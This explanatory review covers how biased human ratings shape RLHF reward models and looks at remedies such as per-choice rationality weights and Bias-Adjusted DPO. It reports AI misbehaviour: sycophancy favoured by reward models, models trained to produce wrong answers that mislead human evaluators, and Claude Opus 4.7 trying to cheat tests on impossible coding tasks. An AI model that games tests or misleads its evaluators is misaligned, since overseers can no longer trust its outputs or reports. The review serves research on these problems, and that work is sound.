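Suppose the original model endorses a user's misconception 20% of the time, endorsements score 0.5 points higher than corrections, and λ is 0.5. If corrections score zero, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34. Training then raises the share of endorsements from 20% to 40%. The same bias adds fewer percentage points when the original model rarely endorses the misconception, raising a share of 1% to only 2.7%.

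A test with weak optimisation can mislead, because strong optimisation depends on the highest scores, not the average, and can shift the model in the opposite direction. Suppose the original model endorses and corrects equally often. Corrections all score 0.5. Nine in ten endorsements score 0, and the tenth is so persuasive that it scores 3. Endorsements score lower on average (0.3), and when λ is 5 their share falls slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. Lowering λ strengthens the optimisation and makes the few persuasive endorsements much more common, so the share of endorsements rises to 64% when λ is 1 and 94% when λ is 0.5.

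Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward model's scores back to raters. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data, the gap in average score between endorsements and corrections equals the average log odds that raters choose an endorsement over a correction. Endorsements can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if raters choose each of nine endorsements 60% of the time and a tenth only 1% of the time, endorsements win 54% of the comparisons, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would favour corrections.

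To test real reward models, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets (best-of-N selection) increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

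These results support the claim that optimisation pushes a model towards the answers its reward model scores higher, whether they are true or false. On most prompts, true answers scored higher. The experiment doesn't show that raters' biases caused the cases where false answers scored higher, because the reward models had already been trained and some may have been unable to identify the right answer. The proofs also assume that training reaches its ideal end state, which real training only approximates.

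### Do evaluators find wrong answers more convincing after RLHF?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from language models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model answered two-option questions about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each.

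The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

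The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
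|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, but accuracy hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

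Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. The outputs, however, had changed. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's own tests and were harder to read. These changes don't require an intention to deceive, because training makes whatever scores well more common.

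The three-minute time limit probably made the evaluators easier to mislead. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Raters in ordinary work may be just as rushed, but the figures don't apply to someone who has time to read the source.

In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. The models were then correct more often, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

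In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original study's code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the study's main claim.

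The retest covered only one setting, so the other results remain uncertain. The programming experiment is also limited because its reward came from two easy tests, not from people's ratings. That reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63), but the experiment still mainly shows what happens when a developer rewards programs for passing weak tests. The study therefore does not prove that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Finding out whether it does would require another test with the bugs fixed and new human evaluators.

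### Why ordinary checks can miss the problem

If a developer tests reward models on the choices of equally biased raters, a biased model does better than an accurate one. In the example with answers A and B, a reward model that scores B higher predicts 57% of raters' choices, while one that scores the answers by their true quality predicts 43%, so a developer who compared the two would keep the biased one.

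Random errors are hard to notice too, as the 0.9-point fall in accuracy in Wu's experiment shows. Statistical tests detected the damage when 10% of labels were reversed, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, and developers rarely have either. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed until somebody inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

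A developer can also ask people to inspect the trained model's answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper about using AI to automate safety research, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that inspection becomes less reliable after training on human approval, because the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose 100 answers contain ten obvious errors, which people catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Training then removes errors in proportion to how often people catch them.

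| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 8 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 9 | 6.5 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 45% | 72% |

Reviewers now miss a larger share of the errors, but they miss fewer in total because the model makes fewer. A rising share of missed errors therefore doesn't prove that training made a model worse. But a reviewer who finds few errors has less reason to feel reassured than before.

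Some biases are easier to spot in a model's answers than others. Users could see the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A false detail in a confident answer can go unnoticed for much longer, because a reader who doesn't know the subject has no reason to question it.

### Why choices alone can't separate values from biases

Developers can't solve the problem by having software infer, from behaviour alone, both what raters value and how they are biased. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so an observer who sees only the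 behaviour can't tell which reward function is hers.

The example with answers A and B shows how this applies to ratings. At least three explanations fit the choices equally well:

| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bias towards B | β | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording misleads raters | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 57% |
| B really is better | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 57% |
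| Raters tend to pick the worse answer | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 | −1 | 57% |

The last explanation needs a negative β, which the standard model rules out. That rule is an assumption about raters, though a very reasonable one. Even a million more choices between A and B would not distinguish the three explanations, because they all predict the same choices.

Scientists often deal with such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this doesn't help either. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. A sensible account of her values and biases also has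 a counterpart of almost the same length, in which all her wants are reversed and she always fails to get what she wants.

The proof is limited because it depends on describing the explanations in a "reasonable" programming language, and because the paper offers only arguments, not a proof, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. People also infer one another's wishes every day with fair success. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

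Developers already make such an assumption when they call the effect of confident wording an error. Almost everyone would agree that wording shouldn't count in judgments of accuracy. People may disagree about whether it should count in judgments of comfort or politeness, and collecting more preference data can't resolve that disagreement.

### Learning from a bias that the developer understands

Biased choices can be useful evidence of people's goals if a developer has a good model of the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known goals and known biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. A program then tried to infer the goals from the behaviour. When it had the correct model of the bias and enough data, it inferred the goals better from most types of biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour.

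In one example, a driver may or may not care about speed. A rational driver behaves the same way in either case, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if she cares about speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so the observer can infer her preference from whether she makes this mistake.

Chan and colleagues also found that when the program treated systematic biases as random noise, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its guesses before it saw any behaviour. Likewise, someone who trusted the ratings of A and B would be confidently wrong about which was better, while someone who ignored them would have no view. Assuming the right type of bias still helped even when the assumed strength was wrong.

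These results come from simulations, most of them very simple, in which the researchers chose the biases. Real raters have several biases at once, which vary with the person, the task and perhaps the time of day. The results are a reason to study raters' biases closely, but they don't show that anyone can yet model those biases well enough.

### Random errors and checkable answers

More data can make up for random errors. If 20% of labels flip at random, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to estimate a small difference in quality as well as without the flips. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin in which reward models still worked when up to 30–40% of labels were randomly reversed.

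For tasks with checkable answers, an automatic check avoids raters' biases because it gives no extra points for confidence or flattery. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the check still rewards bad outputs, the developer specified it badly.

Automatic checks also have weaknesses. A program can pass two easy tests and fail the other 32, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

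Many important questions also have no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues contrast "crisp" tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, with "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model. People's judgement on those harder tasks is systematically flawed, and a developer who trains a model on their approval has no independent result to check that approval against.

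## Ways to prevent or correct biased ratings

When a task has no answer key, developers can't identify biased ratings by checking them for errors. They can still organize the rating work so that fewer biases arise or so that the biases cancel out. They can also correct the ratings statistically or have an AI judge instead, but both methods require someone to decide which preferences count as biases.

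### Balanced positions and simultaneous release

Balancing positions means showing each answer on the left exactly as often as on the right. This targets position bias, and the case for it is mostly arithmetic, since both answers get the same advantage from the side they appear on. Random shuffling balances positions only approximately. In 20 comparisons between two models, the chance that one of them lands on the left at least 14 times is about 12%, so exact balance matters most in small tests. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend varying the order to check for raters who settle for the first acceptable answer.

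Simultaneous release means putting the outputs of every system in a comparison into raters' queues at the same time. It is meant to counter the effects of the hour and the day of the week, and of sudden shifts such as the drop in Bing's scores that may have been linked to a religious festival. Thomas and colleagues note that an existing system and a new one can be scored hours or days apart, or years apart on a long-running public benchmark. A team that evaluates its systems daily could have raters judge at the same hour each day, but judging different pages on different days could still give one system an advantage of up to two points.

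If every judge's queue mixes pages from both systems, two equally good systems should get the same average score, regardless of when the judges work. That average may still be too high or too low, so the developer shouldn't compare it with last month's. For that comparison, she would need to have some of last month's pages scored again alongside the new ones.

The evidence for simultaneous release is indirect. Bing's records show that the time of judging can distort a comparison, but not whether simultaneous release prevents the distortion.

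### Breaks and session limits

Breaks and session limits are meant to reduce fatigue, and perhaps habituation. In Mackworth's clock-watching test, people who rested every other half-hour kept up their early performance. For people who rate text, the case for them relies on Bing's records, in which scores rose by about 1.1 points per hour within a session. If the rise is steady, the average score is about 2.2 points above the starting score in a four-hour session and 0.5 points above it in a one-hour session.

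This calculation assumes that a break returns the rater to her starting point. The records aren't enough to confirm this, because judges chose when to rest. They are also of little help in deciding how long a break should be. Thomas and colleagues reached much the same conclusions whether they counted a gap of 30 minutes or of several hours as the end of a session.

Short sessions may also have a drawback. The first score in a Bing session influenced roughly the next ten, so splitting one long session into four could let first scores affect about 40 labels instead of ten. A developer could start each session with a few practice items of mixed quality and discard those scores, though this too would need testing.

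Raters may also resist breaks that cost them money. Someone who earns three cents for a label that takes 15 seconds loses $1.20 by resting for ten minutes. She may skip the break or hurry afterward to make up the lost pay, so a developer who wants raters to rest should probably pay them for the time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest helping raters under strain through psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure to distressing material. They argue that these measures may improve both the data and the raters' wellbeing, but they have not tested this. They propose experiments that would compare raters under neutral and stressful conditions, and raters with and without training in regulating their emotions. Protecting raters from harm is justified whatever the experiments find, and the experiments themselves would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

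### Separate questions for accuracy and style

Asking raters about each quality separately is meant to reduce the halo effect, which can go unnoticed when they make a single overall choice. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) separates helpfulness from safety by instructing raters to score helpfulness from 0 to 3 on quality, clarity and completeness alone, without considering possible harm. A clear recipe for a poison could therefore score 3 for helpfulness, and its danger would have to be recorded under a separate safety question.

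There is some evidence that asking raters to judge each quality separately produces better training data. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends this approach and cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which separate ratings outperformed a single overall rating.

Asking about accuracy in a separate question doesn't guarantee that raters will judge it independently. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of raters specifically to mark errors, and they still missed about nine-tenths of the factual errors in assertive answers. A stronger remedy would be to have different people rate accuracy and to show them plain text without headings or bold type. Confident wording is harder to remove than formatting because changing it can change the claim. For example, "the dose is probably 5 mg" doesn't mean the same thing as "the dose is 5 mg".

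The developer must also decide how much each quality counts. Suppose answer A scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for style, while answer B scores 2 and 3. B wins if the two qualities count equally, but A wins if accuracy counts three times as much. If raters answer only one overall question, each rater makes this decision herself, perhaps without knowing it.

### Confidence ratings and consistency checks

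Confidence ratings are meant to identify choices that reflect little or no preference. Wu recommends confidence calibration but has not tested it as a remedy. In a calibrated group, raters who say they are 80% sure are right about 80% of the time. A developer can check this with gold items, which have known correct answers, and then give less weight to choices that raters are unsure about.

Giving more weight to confident ratings could make the results worse when an answer is wrong but convincing. Suppose six of ten raters choose a confident false answer, and all six feel sure. The other four choose the true answer, but only two of them feel sure. The false answer gets 60% of all the votes and 75% of the confident ones. Confidence ratings can help identify weak preferences, but not mistakes that raters are sure about.

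Wu also suggests tournaments with consistency checks. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. Someone who clicks at random will fail this test a quarter of the time, so over ten separate sets of three answers she has a 94% chance of failing at least once. But the checks won't catch a rater who always prefers the longest answer, because her choices will be consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues would test raters' consistency by repeating some items and rewording others. They found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Attention checks also miss some inconsistent raters. Repeating every item would be expensive, but they think a small set of repeats could be informative, though they don't know how small it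 could be.

Neither method is designed to stop raters from deferring to an AI. Showing raters arguments for both answers, holding debates and rewarding accuracy are meant to do that.

### Lowering beta for suspect choices

Statistical methods can correct for bias after raters have made their choices. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give each choice its own rationality parameter, β, with a lower value for choices that seem biased.

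One example is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

An AI bias detector looks at the question, the two answers and the choice, then estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the choice. The formula for β is:

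β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30.

| Estimated probability of bias (D) | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

When the reward model scores two answers equally, a choice with a β of 0.05 shifts the scores about a twentieth as much as a choice with a β of 1. The developer therefore keeps the suspect choice in the data, but it has very little effect on the reward model.

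Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias, a collection of questions about 29 kinds of bias, with each question reduced to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated the human raters by recording three choices of the biased answer for every choice of the correct one. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters.

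The model trained with the adjusted β answered 67.6% of 2,900 test questions correctly. Mistral-7B had scored 42.4% before this training, and models trained with a fixed β scored about 2%.

Changing a fixed β only stretches or shrinks the gap in scores, so the biased answer still scores higher because it was picked in three-quarters of the choices. But if the detector lowers β to 0.05 for the three biased choices and leaves it at 0.95 for the correct one, the biased choices have a combined weight of only 0.15, and the correct answer gets the higher score.

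| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the untrained model was a low baseline. The result with five biased choices is only slightly better than guessing.

The method also depends heavily on the detector. The detector for CogBias was another version of Mistral-7B. It identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which it tended to choose the wrong answer and reversed its scores for those. On 21 types where the detector was more than 85% accurate, the adjusted β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On four types where it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

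A detector that can spot the biased answer in 82% of pairs could label the pairs itself. Its labels would be far more accurate than the simulated raters' choices, only 25% of which were correct. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β. Comparing it with training on the detector's own labels would show whether the raters' choices added anything.

A smaller test with 21 questions compared setting β by choice with setting it by question. Adjusting β for biased choices produced 54.6% correct answers. Lowering it for every choice on a question likely to provoke bias produced 9.4%, about the same as a fixed β. If a question misleads most people, the most useful choices come from the few who get it right, and lowering β for the whole question discounts those choices too.

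The test questions have known answers and involve well-studied fallacies. Ordinary chatbot ratings are harder to correct this way. A detector would need an accurate assessment of the user's work to tell flattery from deserved praise.

### Subtracting a preference that the developer names

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, take a different approach, which they call Bias-Adjusted DPO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The developer names a feature that shouldn't influence the model, such as length, and the method estimates how strongly each rater favours it:

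P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + t × (a(A) − a(B)))))

Here a is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and t is how strongly the rater prefers that feature. The extra term disappears if both answers have the feature or neither does. This method resembles the style correction on public leaderboards, but it works during training.

Suppose t is 1, A is long and B is short, and the model currently gives them equal scores. The formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Each choice of A shifts the scores with a weight of 0.27, and each choice of B with a weight of 0.73. If 73% of raters do choose A, the two effects cancel and the model doesn't learn to write longer answers. Ordinary DPO would give each choice a weight of 0.5, so the majority for A would move the model towards longer answers.

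Ferrara and colleagues first tested Bias-Adjusted DPO on answers signed with names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. They simulated 60 raters with known preferences for certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured type of name from about 50% to between 96% and 99%. Bias-Adjusted DPO removed 81% to 95% of that increase.

Another experiment used 30,847 judgements by 227 real people. Ordinary DPO made answers 96 tokens longer on average in a small model and 68 tokens longer in a larger one. The adjusted method removed about half of the increase in both models. That may be about right, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

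To check, the researchers compared how well each trained model predicted new human choices on pairs that did and didn't differ in length. After ordinary DPO, the small model's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on pairs that differed, which suggests it had learned to rely on length. After the adjustment, the gap was two points or less. Another method, which penalises length, removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens, but the gap became negative, which suggests the model had started to favour short answers.

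The adjustment removes only the preferences that the developer specifies. When the researchers applied the rival length penalty at its published strength, it shortened answers to 138 tokens but shifted the model towards formatting. The share of answers with headings, lists or other formatting rose from 58% before preference training to 70%.

Bias-Adjusted DPO doesn't need an AI to inspect every choice, but software must be able to detect the feature, so the method is better suited to length than to subtle mistakes in reasoning. Its estimates for individual raters could also help identify people with strong biases, and Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the estimates as personal data.

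The raters' choices can't show how much of a shared preference is a bias. Suppose two raters have t values of 0.5 and 1.5, and length adds nothing to quality. Their choices would be the same if the values were −0.5 and 0.5 and length really added one point. The choices show that one rater favours length more than the other, but not which is closer to the truth. By default, the method keeps the named feature about as common as it was before preference training. A developer can set a different target, but Ferrara and colleagues call this "a normative decision" that the raters' choices can't settle.

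### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, hungry or bored, and they can judge every pair under the same conditions. But they have their own biases, and repeated judgments from one model aren't independent of each other.

Wu tested fifteen models as judges. Each model chose between two answers from the hh-rlhf dataset and explained why. Wu then falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

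The nine models could correct the false claim by rereading their earlier reasons, which Wu's human raters could not do. When the models had given a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the claim almost every time.

When a message correctly stated a model's choice but applied social pressure to change it, most models gave way. The median rate of giving way across 13 models was 91.4%. Wu concludes that AI judges are not a straightforward replacement for people. However, the tests included older and cheaper models such as GPT-4o mini, and a judge that reads two answers once and returns a verdict does not face this pressure. The result is more worrying for judges that discuss their verdicts with people or other models.

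AI judges can also be influenced by position, length and popularity, as people can. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested 16 models for six biases, including a preference for their own answers. To test for the bandwagon effect, they added a false statement that 85% of people preferred one of the answers. Across the six tests, about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias. That figure should be compared with chance, because a judge that chose at random would count as biased 25% of the time on some of the tests. The models are also several generations old.

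Position bias is fairly easy to reduce. Horter and colleagues ran their CogBias detector on each pair of answers in both orders and combined the results. Length bias is harder to reduce, because reversing the order doesn't change the length of either answer.

More recently, Ferrara and colleagues used an AI judge to score their trained models. For the larger model, scores rose almost in step with average answer length, from 4.9 at about 310 tokens to 6.7 at about 383. Some of the longer answers may have been better, since the shortest came from the model before preference training. Ferrara and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether a lower score meant a worse answer or just a shorter one.

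An AI judge is probably most useful where its mistakes differ from those of human raters. If raters tend to miss false claims late in a shift, a judge that checks every claim could send the doubtful ones back for a second look. If the judge and the raters both favour long answers, their agreement is weak evidence that the longer answer is better.

### Who decides what counts as bias

The woman who preferred a kind comment on her cover letter to a blunt one showed either a bias or a reasonable taste, depending on what the developer wanted to know. Coyne argues that developers often don't make clear what they want to know, and distinguishes three roles raters can play.

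Raters can act as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. They can also have authority, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne thinks a randomly chosen, representative group of raters could have this authority, much like a small legislature, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

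| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What a dissenting rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers | The rater may have misread what the designers want |
| Is this dose of medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | Somebody is wrong, so check the dose |
| Are these song lyrics offensive? | Evidence about a community | Opinion is divided, so record the division |
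| Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | The rater has cast a vote, and it counts |

The right remedy depends on which of these roles the raters have. Removing raters who disagree with the designers makes sense if their job is to apply the designers' judgement, but not if they are there to represent the public. Lowering β for suspect choices suits questions of fact, where a choice can be mistaken. It would be inappropriate for raters with authority, because a developer who can discount their votes isn't bound by them.

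Developers have differed in how far they let raters use their own judgement. Coyne quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers, who wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". When selecting raters, they marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne warns that a company may select raters who share its views, then present its model's behaviour as the public's choice, and so appear less responsible for the results.

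D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that in current practice, developers instruct raters and filter out or merge their disagreements, so the ratings reflect a narrow set of values that outsiders can't easily examine. Correcting for bias adds more such decisions. Ferrara and colleagues say that the people affected should help decide which features count as biases.

Coyne would leave style largely to the designers, partly because a company owns its product and has an interest in how it speaks to users. This is reasonable for a choice between a cheerful and a formal tone. It is less convincing for flattery, which can give users a false idea of their work or conduct, even though it may look like a matter of tone.

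### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that correcting people's choices is paternalistic, because the developer decides that a rater who chose answer B would have preferred A if she had been thinking clearly. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of letting an AI decide what is true despite what people have explicitly said. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a model trained on biased choices could pass the errors on to users who rarely question its answers.

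The reply works well for the Linda problem, where the rules of probability show that the usual choice is wrong. But experiments only show how people behave in general, so the detector still has to infer why a particular rater made a particular choice. On CogBias, it misidentified the more biased answer in about 18% of pairs. The reply is weaker still for matters of taste, because an experiment can show that people like warm answers without showing that they are wrong to like them.

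Whether discounting a rating is paternalistic depends partly on whose choice the developer overrides. Paternalism usually means overriding someone's choice for her own good. A paid rater who misjudges an AI's answer to a stranger's medical question loses nothing when the developer discounts her rating, and the stranger may benefit. A user who gives a thumbs-up to the tone of her own chatbot has a much stronger claim to have her choice respected.

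A developer who leaves the ratings uncorrected is also making an assumption, because a fixed β treats careful and careless choices as equally reliable. A less paternalistic method would be to show the rater why her choice looks biased and let her change it. If she sees that a feminist bank teller is still a bank teller, she will probably correct herself. If she learns that she chose the kind answer for its tone and still prefers it, the developer has better reason to accept her choice than to overrule it because a detector flagged it. Asking about every suspect choice would be expensive, but a random sample would show how often raters agree that they made a mistake.
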